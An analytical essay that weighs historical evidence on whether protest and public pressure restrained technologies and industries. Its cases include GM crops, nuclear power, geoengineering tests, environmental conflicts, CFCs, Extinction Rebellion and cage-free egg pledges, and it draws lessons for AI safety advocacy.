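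William Gamson also found that, of 53 American protest groups, those that used disruption won more often. He measured whether a group got what it wanted from its opponent, while Feinberg and colleagues measured whether onlookers approved, which may explain why his results seem to conflict with the experiments. Many of Gamson's groups were trade unions, and an employer losing money to a strike may give in even if the public dislikes the strikers.

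Research by Paul Schumaker, which Giugni cites, supports this explanation. He found that disruptive tactics worked better when a conflict involved only the protesters and their target than when the wider public became involved. Gamson's violent groups may also have been winning before they used violence. The experiments avoid this problem because participants were randomly assigned to read about different tactics.

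AI safety advocates should choose tactics according to who has to give in. If engineers at an AI company refused to work on a dangerous system, they would hurt the company directly, much as strikers do. Activists who blocked a public road outside the same office would mostly inconvenience commuters, and the company could keep training its systems. When the demand is for a law, tactics that anger voters are riskier because legislators also have to worry about what voters think. Disruption is most promising where the public already supports the demand and the disruption falls mainly on the company.

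## How often has public pressure held back a technology?

People who want to slow or halt AI development want to know specifically whether protest has ever stopped a technology that rich companies or governments wanted. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) is the most direct attempt to find out. Charlie Harrison did the work as a summer project with the Existential Risk Alliance and disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests.

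He was answering Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who argues in *The Coming Wave* that "proliferation is the default". Suleyman draws mainly on general-purpose technologies, such as printing and electricity, which spread through the whole economy and make other inventions possible. The Ottoman Empire did not license a press for Turkish books until 1727, and Japan's shoguns shut out most foreign technology for more than two centuries, but both societies eventually let the technologies in.

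Harrison replies that a temporary delay can be enough. A few years would matter a great deal to people who expect dangerous AI within a decade, and the Ottoman delay lasted more than two centuries. He also thinks general-purpose technologies are the wrong reference class, because individual tinkerers developed many of them, whereas a few rich companies build the most advanced AI while the United States competes with China.

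He therefore looked for technologies that resembled AI in what drove their development and in why people wanted to restrain them. To compare the drivers, he asked who was building each technology and how much money, military advantage or knowledge they expected from it. To compare the reasons for restraint, he asked whether people feared a catastrophe, whether a "warning shot" had already demonstrated the danger, and what the public would lose without the technology.

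The point about delay is good, but Harrison's reference class is less convincing. He picked only technologies that someone had restrained, so the class contains no failed campaigns. A class chosen for rich backers and military rivalry should contain many, because those features should make a technology harder to stop.

### Harrison's estimates

Harrison counted anything from street demonstrations to open letters as protest, and estimated its counterfactual effect in each case. He also covered CFCs (chemicals that damage the ozone layer) and British climate policy, which are not in the table.

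| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Harvard's SCoPEx geoengineering experiment cancelled | 30–60 |
| Europe's de facto moratorium on GM crops | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's turn towards arms control in the 1980s | 20–40 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| Britain's SPICE geoengineering experiment cancelled | 10–30 |
| Nuclear treaties that followed Reagan's turn | 5–15 |
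| Kazakhstan gives up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandons its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |

If Europe had a 20% chance of a moratorium without any protest, Harrison's figure implies a 50–70% chance with it.

These numbers are personal judgements, mostly based on two to four hours of research per case, and Harrison says he may have missed important history. He wrongly lists Italy among the countries that never introduced nuclear power (it ran reactors until voters turned against them in a 1987 referendum), and he dates the letter against SCoPEx a year too late.

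Harrison's first version also measured the effect of protest incorrectly. He subtracted the chance of the outcome without protest from 100%, as if protest had made the outcome certain. If a ban had a 60% chance without protest and a 75% chance with it, this method would put the effect of protest at 40 percentage points instead of 15. Harrison changed his definition after a commenter pointed out that an event can happen without having been certain beforehand.

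The midpoints of the eight ranges average about 23 points, but that is too high for a new protest because the cases were selected for their success. The estimates are more useful for choosing which cases to examine closely.

### GM crops in Europe

European campaigners wanted governments to stop approving genetically modified (GM) crops and shops to stop selling food made from them. Harrison spent much longer on this case, reading for 70 to 80 hours and surveying six historians. He found that most Europeans hardly knew what the technology was in the mid-1980s. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

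Two events unrelated to GM crops helped set off the backlash against GM food. In March 1996, as the first shipments were arriving, Britain was in the middle of the mad cow disease scare. In February 1997, scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Newspapers became more hostile to GM food, and campaigners who had been organising since the 1980s were ready to use the opportunity. Their protests were often small. Some activists dressed as superheroes occupied the offices of Monsanto, the leading GM seed company.

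Starting in 1997, several governments banned GM crops that the European Union had approved, and by spring 1999 the major supermarkets were removing GM ingredients. ASIL's *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* says that at a meeting of environment ministers that June, Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they opposed new approvals.

The EU never formally adopted a moratorium, and denied having one when the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). A WTO panel found that one had been in force from June 1999 to at least August 2003, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a summary by the US government's trade office. The five governments, the European Commission or both had prevented decisions on applications, according to InforMEA, a United Nations information service on environmental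 treaties.

Campaigners against GM crops had several advantages apart from their own efforts. Green parties sat in the French and German governments. Shoppers gained little from the crops beyond slightly lower prices. Most importantly, a company needed approval before it could sell a new crop, so a few reluctant governments could keep it off the market by doing nothing. Without a similar requirement for AI, government inaction lets developers proceed.

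Harrison's estimate of 30–50 points seems reasonable, though mad cow disease might have led to strict rules without any campaign. The United States is a rough comparison, since the same companies sold the same crops there. By 2018 American farmers were growing more than 70 million hectares of them, against about 0.1 million in Europe. But Europe and the United States differed in many ways besides the strength of protest, including how regulators made decisions and how much people trusted them.

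Harrison also argued that the biotechnology companies had lobbied harder than AI companies were lobbying in 2023. He valued OpenAI at about $30 billion and Anthropic at about $5 billion. Both are now worth many times as much, so AI safety advocates can no longer take much reassurance from his comparison.

The moratorium lasted only a few years, but its effects lasted much longer. After the WTO complaint, the EU decided on ten applications and began reviewing more than 30 others, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*. The WTO imposed no sanctions, and *Contested frames*, by Lieberman and Zito, found that GM foods were still hard to buy in Europe four years after the ruling. But European farmers have fed imported GM soya to their animals throughout, so the campaign did far more to stop Europeans from growing GM crops than to stop them from using them.

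In June 2026 the EU relaxed its rules for some gene-edited plants, but not for the older GM crops. Gene-edited plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding will be exempt from GM law once regulators have verified this, according to the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*. Other gene-edited plants stay under the existing rules, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). The Commission says the change will apply from July 2028, 29 years after the five governments made their declaration.

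### Nuclear power in 18 countries

Opponents of nuclear power wanted governments to cancel planned plants and close existing ones. Their movement is the best case for estimating how often public pressure works, because many similar countries faced the same decision at about the same time.

Kolb's *Protest and Opportunities* compared the anti-nuclear movement in 18 industrialised democracies. Most earlier comparisons covered four countries or fewer, nearly always including some of France, Germany, Sweden and the United States, where the movement was strong. Because scholars chose the most visible movements, they left out some of the most complete victories, in Denmark, Ireland and Luxembourg, where Kolb says opponents prevented the construction of any nuclear plants.

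Four of the 18 countries (22%) had given up nuclear power before the Chernobyl accident in 1986: Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway. Today those four and three others (39% of the 18) have no working nuclear power plant. Austria voted in 1978 not to open the one it had built, Italy closed its plants after the 1987 referendum, and Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023.

Protest was not the only reason countries scaled back their nuclear plans. Norway had plenty of hydroelectric power, and several countries needed less new electricity after the oil crises of the 1970s than planners had expected. For the period before Chernobyl, Kolb measured success as the share of a country's planned nuclear capacity that it never built. This measure includes partial victories, but it also counts plants that a government would have dropped anyway because of cost. He acknowledges that some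 scholars doubt whether protest caused the cuts.

Germany's anti-nuclear movement took about half a century to win. The Green party grew out of the movement in the 1970s and in 1998 joined a national government, which decided on a slow phase-out. In 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the life of the plants, which was worth about €73 billion in extra profits to their owners. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011, Merkel faced huge protests and the prospect of Green gains in state elections, and she reversed course within days. Harrison gives protest 10–30 points of credit for the phase-out. That range could be too low if it covers only the 2011 demonstrations, because without the earlier movement Merkel would have had no Green party to fear.

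Germany kept to its plan to close its nuclear plants even when Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised energy prices, and the plants' owners are now dismantling them. Belgium delayed its own phase-out after the invasion and repealed the phase-out law in 2025.

Opponents can also hold a technology back without getting it banned. In the United States, safety regulation raised the cost of building a nuclear plant about tenfold, according to *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* by the research group AI Impacts. Companies usually learn to build a technology more cheaply as they build more of it. From about 1970, American companies built fewer plants and so learned less, which kept nuclear power expensive and discouraged further building. AI Impacts is unsure whether limits on AI products would slow AI in the same way, because developers may be able to improve their systems while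 releasing little to the public.

### The Nuclear Freeze

In the early 1980s the Nuclear Freeze campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It collected several million signatures, won referendums in nine states and got a resolution through the House of Representatives. But neither superpower froze its arsenal, so the campaign failed on Gamson's measure of new advantages.

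The nuclear freeze movement may still have changed what President Reagan did. He at first suggested that the Soviets had manipulated the protesters, but later told them "I'm with you". In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The superpowers agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles in 1987 and to cut their long-range weapons in 1991, which went further than a freeze.

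By then the campaign had lost most of its strength, and other causes had become more important. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, made concessions that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. Reagan had also disliked nuclear weapons long before the campaign began. Giugni's finding that American peace protests didn't reduce military spending is another reason for caution. Harrison gives protest only 5–15 points for the treaties, and even that depends on a long chain of events, from petitions to Reagan's rhetoric to negotiations.

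The United States withdrew from the 1987 treaty in 2019, and the last successor to the 1991 treaty expired in February 2026. Even so, the world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s.

A movement in Soviet Kazakhstan, led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov, made a narrower demand and got a clearer result. It began protesting against nuclear tests in 1989, and the authorities cancelled 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year. The test site closed two years later.

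### Two cancelled experiments

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Its opponents fear unpredictable side effects and think the prospect of a quick fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions. They have focused on stopping early experiments.

SPICE, a British university project, announced an outdoor test in September 2011 and postponed it within two weeks. The campaigning organisation ETC Group published an open letter against the test later on the day of the postponement, and more than 50 groups eventually signed it. The letter therefore can't have caused the postponement, although the test's organisers had expected opposition. The researchers cancelled the test the following spring. Their lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest, because several engineers on the project had applied for a patent on a related balloon.

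The evidence that protest made a difference is stronger for SCoPEx, a Harvard project that planned to test its equipment over northern Sweden without releasing any particles. In February 2021, Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, demanded that Harvard call off the flight. The project's advisory committee put the flight on hold about a month later. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without having flown the equipment.

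AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at about a thousandth of the cost. But no company could charge everyone who benefited from a cooler climate, so few people stood to lose money when the experiments stopped. AI developers, by contrast, expect to collect much of the value of their systems. Universities also have less money at stake than companies that have built data centres, and care a lot about their reputation. Harrison concludes that the best time to protest against AI might have been the 2010s, when he thinks universities still led the research.

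The restraint on geoengineering has also weakened. An American start-up released small amounts of sulphur from balloons in Mexico in 2022, which led the Mexican government to announce a ban. In 2025 ARIA, a British government research agency, announced funding for small outdoor experiments. Opponents have gained more than a decade without a large test. AI campaigners would consider a similar delay a great success, but the dispute over geoengineering continues.

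### The technologies that spread anyway

A base rate would also have to include the technologies that people opposed without effect. English textile workers smashed machines in the 1810s, but the machines still spread. Churches condemned in vitro fertilisation, which has since produced millions of children. Residents of many towns objected to mobile phone masts but got them anyway. If we count by country, GM crops in the United States and nuclear power in France also belong on this list.

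The existing lists leave out, by design, technologies that spread despite opposition. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* includes a case only if someone gave up a valuable technology because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* contains three investigated cases (geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers) and 11 that the group considers plausible but has not investigated. Nobody knows how many technologies people opposed without success. If all 14 cases hold up, the success rate would be 41% with 20 such failures and about 7% with 200.

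The number of technologies that have been held back is uncertain too. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that we undercount restraint, because people forget technologies that nobody built or assume they would never have worked. Maas has since collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which need further investigation. But he thinks concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure explains only a few of the cases he has studied. Others ended because of cost, rivalry between officials or a better alternative. Some may not be cases of restraint at all. For example, Maas suggests that American drivers in the early 1900s gave up electric cars partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but the batteries of the time also limited electric cars' range.

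A base rate can sometimes be calculated for a single technology. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, so between 71% and 76% of the programmes left no lasting arsenal. This is strong evidence that states don't always build the most powerful weapon they can. But it provides little evidence about the effect of public pressure, since many of those governments relied on an ally's weapons, ran short of money or gave in to American diplomacy.

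A reliable estimate of how often public pressure holds back a technology would need a sample of technologies chosen when opposition began, before anyone knew the outcome. Baumgartner and colleagues chose lobbying issues this way, and Gamson chose protest groups in roughly the same way, but nobody seems to have done it for technologies. Researchers might be able to start with AI. Tech Policy Press' *The World Is Already Resisting AI* describes the AI Resist List, a public database of lawsuits, union campaigns, local protests and other opposition to the AI industry. If someone followed every entry to its outcome, including the failures, the list could provide the total number of cases needed to calculate a rate.

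Until then, the 39% from nuclear power is the closest available figure to a base rate, but it applies to one country at a time, so it would mislead anyone who wants to stop superintelligence everywhere. The danger from nuclear power grows roughly with the number of plants, so a country that closes half of them removes about half the risk. AI Impacts points out that a single AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, campaigners could match the anti-nuclear movement's record by succeeding in 7 of 18 countries and still fail, because developers in the other 11 would carry on.

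### What an analogy can do without a rate

Many writers on AI policy use nuclear history for purposes that don't require a success rate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on it. Critics of the comparison object that AI is software with thousands of uses, that private companies lead its development, and that inspectors can't detect it as they can uranium. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two technologies differ.

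People working on AI policy can draw concepts from nuclear history and learn which mistakes to avoid. Some writers on AI have adapted nuclear strategists' theory of deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states hold back from a race to superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's project. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, in one account because it saw an attempt to lock in American dominance. A proposal to ban superintelligence could fail for the same reason if it left one country permanently ahead.

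Campaigners can also cite the plan's history when someone says no government would even discuss a bold proposal. Between 1944 and 1951, senior officials and scientists seriously considered giving up national control of the most powerful weapon in the world.

Nuclear inspectors track uranium. For AI, several of the works propose tracking advanced computer chips instead. But anyone who obtains a copy of a trained AI system can run it without repeating the training, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent. A treaty based on chips alone would therefore have a gap that nuclear treaties don't.

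Hatz's favourable verdict partly reflects how she chose the 43 works. She included only those that used nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, which would have left out writers who considered the comparison and found no lessons. She also reports several scholars' warning that history happened only once, so we can't observe what would have happened otherwise. If plans like the Baruch Plan have a 5% chance of success, its failure was 95% likely; if they have a 50% chance, its failure was 50% likely. Its failure therefore favours the 5% estimate over the 50% estimate by less than two to one, which is weak evidence for estimating the odds of a ban.

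## What do environmental campaigns show, and where does the comparison fail?

The record of defeats is fuller for environmental campaigns than for campaigns against new technologies. Since 2011, academics and activists have been compiling the Environmental Justice Atlas, an online database of conflicts over mines, dams, power plants, waste dumps and similar projects. *Environmental conflicts and defenders* (Scheidel, Del Bene and colleagues, 2020) analysed 2,743 of these conflicts. In 11% of them, the developer or the government cancelled the project.

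Studies of parts of the atlas give higher figures. The Gaia Foundation cites research on 346 mining conflicts in which resistance stopped one project in five. *Movements shaping climate futures* (Temper et al., 2020) covers several hundred disputes over fossil-fuel and low-carbon energy projects, about a quarter of which stopped or stalled. That share includes delays, which the 11% leaves out.

### How conflicts get into the atlas

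Contributors, including academics, journalists and activists, propose each case and supply published sources, and a team at the Autonomous University of Barcelona checks the entry. So a protest that nobody wrote about can't appear. Scheidel and colleagues call the result a convenience sample, meaning they took the cases they could get, and warn that it doesn't represent all conflicts.

The atlas probably omits small protests that failed quietly more often than any other kind of case, which would make 11% too high. But it may also omit cases where a company dropped its plan at the first complaint. Many of the recorded conflicts are ongoing, so developers may yet cancel some of those projects.

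Peru allows a rough check on the atlas, because its ombudsman's office keeps a separate log of conflicts. *Extractivism of the poor* (Orihuela, Pérez Cavero and Contreras, 2022) compared the two sources. In the atlas, 24% of Peruvian conflicts ended with the project being stopped. Using the 517 conflicts the ombudsman recorded between 2005 and 2019, the paper put the rate of successful resistance at 2–5%. Disputes commonly ended in compensation or a better deal for local people.

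Martinez-Alier (2022), one of the atlas's founders, disputed this comparison in *Reply to Orihuela et al's "Extractivism of the poor"*. He objected that the ombudsman may log several conflicts at one mine, for example when a second village complains. Of the 517 conflicts, 349 concerned mining, and these arose at 175 mines. He also said that the atlas team chooses "emblematic" conflicts, meaning representative ones. But conflicts that activists consider emblematic are probably larger and better organised than most.

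Counting each mine once gives a figure between the two. The atlas listed 18 cancelled projects in Peru at the time, and 18 out of 175 is about 10%. Some of the 18 may not have been mines, and the atlas may have missed some cancellations. Still, this suggests that the atlas's rate for Peru is more than double the true rate. If its rate is too high by the same factor elsewhere, the global rate is about 5%.

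Developers also drop projects for reasons unrelated to protest. *Empirical analysis of Chinese overseas power plant investments* (Lu, Zhou and Simmons, 2023) started from a list of investments instead of a list of conflicts. Chinese firms had invested in 1,393 power units abroad since 1997. By 2020, 5% of all these units and 17% of the coal units had stalled or ended. Coal units were more likely to stall in places with a record of environmental protest, but hydroelectric units were not. Coal was also declining worldwide, and from 2015 more coal projects stalled each year than started, so a coal plant that people fought in those years might well have been cancelled without their opposition.

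Rates can also be far higher than the atlas suggests. In *New Report*, a summary for the environmental think tank Sightline, Moore counts 55 proposals over a decade to export coal, oil or gas from the Pacific Northwest. Forty failed, which Moore attributes to local opposition, unstable energy prices and regulation.

| Cases | Number | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All atlas conflicts (Scheidel and colleagues) | 2,743 | Project cancelled | 11% |
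| Atlas conflicts in Peru (Martinez-Alier) | 76 | Project cancelled | 24% |
| Conflicts in the Peruvian ombudsman's log (Orihuela and colleagues) | 517 | Successful resistance | 2–5% |
| Chinese-backed power units, contested or not (Lu and colleagues) | 1,393 | Cancelled or delayed | 5% |
| Fossil-fuel export plans in one region (Moore) | 55 | Cancelled | 73% |

In the atlas, developers cancelled 17% of projects when opponents mobilised before construction, about twice the rate when opponents mobilised later. Developers cancelled 16% of projects where protesters used ten or more kinds of action, such as petitions, marches and blockades, and 7% where protesters used fewer than five. Suing alone was not significantly associated with cancellation. In the 101 conflicts where opponents started early, used many tactics, sued and challenged the official environmental assessment, the cancellation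 rate was 27%.

Groups that can do all of this have more money and skill than most, and they may oppose weaker projects. Contributors may also describe famous victories in more detail, which would make the winners' tactics look more varied. The advantage of starting early is easier to believe, because a company loses less by abandoning a project it hasn't started building.

Environmental lawsuits can delay projects even when they fail. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* examines American lawsuits over the environmental reviews that federal agencies must complete before approving a project. Judges found a flaw and ordered more work in only 26% of rulings, but the median project spent 19 months in court. AI campaigners could try to delay a data centre that needs a permit in this way, but seldom the training of a new system, because training usually doesn't need a permit.

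### One project or a whole industry

Campaigners can win many local fights without shrinking an industry. *Anti-fossil Fuel Activism and Climate Change* (Cheon, 2026) reports that opponents of Keystone XL, a pipeline meant to carry Canadian oil to the United States, delayed it and eventually helped stop it. The developer proposed the pipeline in 2008 and abandoned it in 2021. Over the same period, American oil production more than doubled.

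Campaigns can win locally without shrinking an industry much. One reason, discussed by Thiri, Villamayor-Tomás and colleagues (2022) in *How social movements contribute to staying within the global carbon budget*, is leakage, which occurs when a country restricts a polluting activity and companies move it abroad, as they often do. If protesters stop 11 of 100 planned plants and the developers build eight of those 11 elsewhere, the residents of 11 places have won, but the industry is only 3% smaller than planned. Newell and Adow cite a UN-backed report that found governments planning to extract 120% more fossil fuel than the most ambitious goal of the Paris climate agreement allows.

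The atlas's rates are therefore a reasonable starting point for estimating a town's chances of keeping out a data centre, but a poor one for estimating whether a campaign can slow AI, because a company blocked in one town can train the same system elsewhere. Local wins would slow the industry only if they became common enough to make computing power scarce or expensive.

### How governments got rid of CFCs

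Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, pressed for a ban on CFCs in spray cans, while DuPont, the largest CFC producer, said the science didn't justify one, according to a timeline from Duke University. Many consumers stopped buying the cans, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most of them. The victory was quick, and this use of CFCs was easy to give up because pump sprays and other propellants worked nearly as well. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration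 and foam, and by the mid-1980s world production had recovered.

In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They signed it before scientists had established that CFCs caused the hole. In 1990 they strengthened the treaty to require a complete phase-out and agreed to help poorer countries pay for it. The protocol has halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

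DuPont changed sides partly because it expected to profit. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's money in the air* that DuPont's economic interests, the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation all shaped the treaty. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and an international limit would create a market for the substitutes that DuPont was well placed to sell. In March 1988, its chairman still told senators that the evidence didn't call for dramatic cuts, in a letter quoted in the Greenpeace paper *Du Pont*. Later that month, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs, according to the business school INSEAD (2026).

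Harrison, whose estimates for other technologies appear above, estimates that protest raised the chance of the national bans in the 1970s by 5–25 percentage points, but raised the chance of the tougher international rules from 1990 by only 1–10 points. The second range may be too low, because the NRDC sued the American government in 1984 for failing to regulate CFCs further, which helped create the threat that Maxwell and Briscoe think influenced DuPont. But campaigners relied on scientists to discover the problem in the first place.

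Even with all these advantages, 13 years passed between the hypothesis and the treaty.

### What did Extinction Rebellion win?

Climate campaigners have had less success, despite having more time. Governments signed the first climate treaty in 1992, yet in 2024 the world emitted over 60% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than in 1990. Still, forecasts of warming by 2100 have fallen by about a degree since the early 2010s, though much of that drop is due to cheap solar panels.

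Extinction Rebellion, a British group that practises mass civil disobedience, is the environmental movement's best-known recent success. It launched in October 2018. Its three demands were a declaration of a climate emergency, net zero emissions by 2025, and a citizens' assembly to lead the government on climate policy (ABC Australia, 2019). In April 2019 its activists occupied four sites in central London. On 1 May the House of Commons declared an emergency, and in June the government wrote a net zero target for 2050 into law. *So what if Extinction Rebellion isn't popular?*, an activist's article in The Independent, presents the declaration and the target as evidence that the protests worked.

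The case that the protests led to the declaration is strong. World Economic Forum's *UK activists are inspiring a 'climate spring' of action across the world*, a Reuters report from that month, describes the declaration as a response to them. But the report also calls the declaration symbolic, and ABC notes that it required no action.

The case that the protests led to the 2050 target is weaker. Quartz's *Extinction Rebellion succeeded where most climate protests fail* points out that the group launched just after a UN report had called for drastic cuts in emissions. The British government asked its official advisers about a tougher target about two weeks before the group's first protest. The advisers recommended 2050 the day after the emergency declaration, but they had been working on the advice for months, so the protests can't have prompted it.

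The protests could still have made ministers more willing to accept the advice. Sinclair, in *the government's 2050 net zero carbon target is not fit for purpose*, quotes YouGov, which found record public concern about the environment in June 2019 and partly credited Extinction Rebellion and Greta Thunberg. Harrison thinks the protests brought the target forward by one to three years and raised the chance of specific emissions cuts by 40–70 percentage points. The second estimate seems too high for the national target, given the progress the government had already made, but is more plausible for the many local councils that set 2030 targets.

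Extinction Rebellion succeeded by the loose criterion of collective benefits but mostly failed by Gamson's stricter criterion of new advantages. Parliament chose a date for net-zero emissions 25 years later than the group had demanded, and the citizens' assembly that parliamentary committees set up could only give advice.

The UK's 2050 net zero target has lost much of its cross-party support since a Conservative government adopted it in 2019. In October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which contains the target, and Reform UK also wants to abandon net zero. A future government could therefore drop the target long before 2050.

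The disruptive groups have faded faster. Extinction Rebellion announced at the start of 2023 that it would move away from public disruption. Parliament gave the police more power over protests in 2022 and 2023. In 2024 a judge sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to four or five years in prison for planning to block the M25, though an appeal court later shortened the sentences. Just Stop Oil ended its street protests in spring 2025, saying that it had won its demand for no new oil and gas licences. Labour had adopted that policy before it took office, and it is hard to tell how much the protests contributed to that decision.

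### How well does AI fit?

Differences between CFCs and fossil fuels help explain why the campaign against CFCs went so much better. AI resembles CFCs in some of these respects and fossil fuels in others.

Scientists could measure ozone from the ground and from satellites, and people who live beside a mine can often see the damage to their river. AI evaluators can test whether a system has dangerous abilities, but a worrying result is easier to dispute than a poisoned river. The success rates of environmental campaigns are therefore too high to apply to AI safety advocacy. However, the American ban on CFCs in spray cans shows that a government will sometimes act on a theory before anyone has measured the damage, at least when the sacrifice is small.

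How much a company gives up under a regulation depends on what it can sell instead. A system that has passed safety tests can replace an untested one for nearly every purpose, so the CFC case is a fair guide to a testing law. A company told to stop building more capable systems has no equivalent product to sell. It could offer narrower tools for particular jobs, but customers would probably pay less for them. An estimate of the odds of a pause or a ban based on the success with CFCs would therefore be too high.

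The small number of producers favours AI campaigners, because a regulator can monitor a few companies more easily than thousands. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and a few companies build the most advanced AI, whereas thousands of firms in dozens of countries extract fossil fuels. On this feature alone, AI campaigners' chances are better than the climate record suggests. The advantage will shrink if advanced systems become cheap to build or copy.

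Governments also had unusually good reasons to limit CFCs without waiting for others. American officials estimated that, even if no other country joined, the limits would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth well over $1 trillion, mainly by preventing skin cancer. A country that cuts its carbon emissions pays the full cost, but most of the benefit goes to the rest of the world. A national AI pause looks more like cutting carbon emissions, since foreign developers could continue and might gain a military lead. The CFC case therefore overstates the odds of a pause. Even the climate record may overstate them, because a country that burns less coal doesn't usually fear that its rivals will gain a military advantage by burning more. The problem is smaller for testing or disclosure rules, which protect a country's own residents from accidents whatever other governments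 do.

DuPont earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs, whereas oil companies and AI developers would be defending their main business. For this reason too, the success rate of CFC campaigns is too high to apply to AI, while that of climate campaigns is about right. But companies in the same industry don't always all resist regulation. DuPont came to prefer a treaty partly because a purely American law would have left its foreign competitors free to keep selling CFCs. A careful AI developer might likewise back a testing law so that its competitors have to follow the same rules.

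The last difference is how the harm arrives. CFCs and carbon dioxide build up over decades, so a late or partial victory still prevents some of the damage. Some AI harms could also build up gradually, but campaigners worry most about a system escaping human control, which could happen suddenly and be impossible to reverse. A rule adopted a year too late might then be worthless, so environmental success rates overstate the chance of winning in time. If a sudden but limited accident came first and acted as a focusing event, the climate record would instead be too pessimistic, but campaigners can't count on such a warning.

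## What do animal welfare campaigns show, and where does the comparison fail?

Environmental campaigners mostly fight projects and governments, but since about 2015 many animal welfare groups have concentrated on companies that buy eggs. They ask these companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs by a set date. *Crunch time for cage-free* (2025), published by Open Philanthropy, which funds such campaigns, counts more than 2,700 companies that have made this pledge. Each pledge has a deadline and a fairly clear test, so these campaigners, unlike those in most other movements, can report how many of the pledges they won have been kept.

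### How a campaign against one company works

Campaigners usually begin in private. They ask for a meeting, point to competitors that have already pledged and offer to help find suppliers. If the company refuses, they go public with petitions, protests, shareholder resolutions or undercover footage from farms. They may also pressure the company's business partners. *Tactics In Practice*, a review by the animal advocacy research group Faunalytics, calls this secondary targeting.

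Once the company gives in, it publishes a pledge, sometimes in a joint press release with the campaigners, and they stop attacking it publicly. Campaigners then check its reports and suppliers and publish rankings. If it backs out, they resume the public attacks. For example, The Humane League's *TELL CORPORATE EXECS* page lets customers write to executives at six companies that the group accuses of abandoning their pledges.

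Cage-free pledges are easy to sign because companies choose their own deadlines. Most American restaurant and convenience chains gave themselves about ten years, according to The Humane League's *The 2025 Eggsposé* (2025), and an executive who signs may well have left before the deadline. One company's pledge also encourages others, and *Cage-free in the US* (2025) finds that most of the big American pledges came in quick succession in 2015 and 2016.

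There is reasonable evidence that the campaigns caused many of these pledges. According to Faunalytics, a 2018 analysis by Founders Pledge, which advises donors, found that many large companies pledged right after a campaign targeted them, and that new pledges stopped when campaigns did. But campaigners may have picked companies that were about to pledge anyway.

Nobody has a full list of the companies that campaigners approached, so the share that agreed is unknown. The closest figure is from Germany, where Lebensmittel Fortschritt's *Masthuhn-Report 2026* (2026) found that 45 of the 64 food companies it examined (70%) had signed up to a higher standard for chickens raised for meat.

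### How many pledges companies kept

In August 2025 the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal welfare groups, reported that companies had kept 92% of the cage-free pledges due by 2024. That figure covers 1,147 companies, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*. But more than 1,000 other pledges were due in 2025, and by February 2026 companies had kept 64% of all pledges due by the end of 2025, according to Faunalytics.

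The 64% includes the older pledges, which makes the record for 2025 look better than it was. If about 1,150 pledges were due by 2024 and another 1,000 in 2025, a 64% rate means companies had kept about 1,375 in total. About 1,070 of those were older pledges, 93% of which had been kept by then. That leaves about 300 of the 1,000 due in 2025, or roughly 30%.

| Pledges | Kept | Measured in |
|---|---|---|
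| Cage-free, due by 2024 | 92% | July 2025 |
| Cage-free, due by 2025 | 64% | February 2026 |
| Cage-free, due in 2025 only (calculated) | about 30% | February 2026 |
| Better Chicken Commitment, due by 2025 | 6% | February 2026 |

The 30% will probably rise, since a pledge counts as kept only when the company says so publicly, and some will report late. Even so, the 92% would have been a very poor predictor of how companies would do in 2025. Companies that could convert easily had probably chosen earlier deadlines. The largest American egg producers made a better forecast. In a survey that Open Philanthropy reported years before the deadline, they expected most hens to still be in cages in 2025, and only about 46% were cage-free that year.

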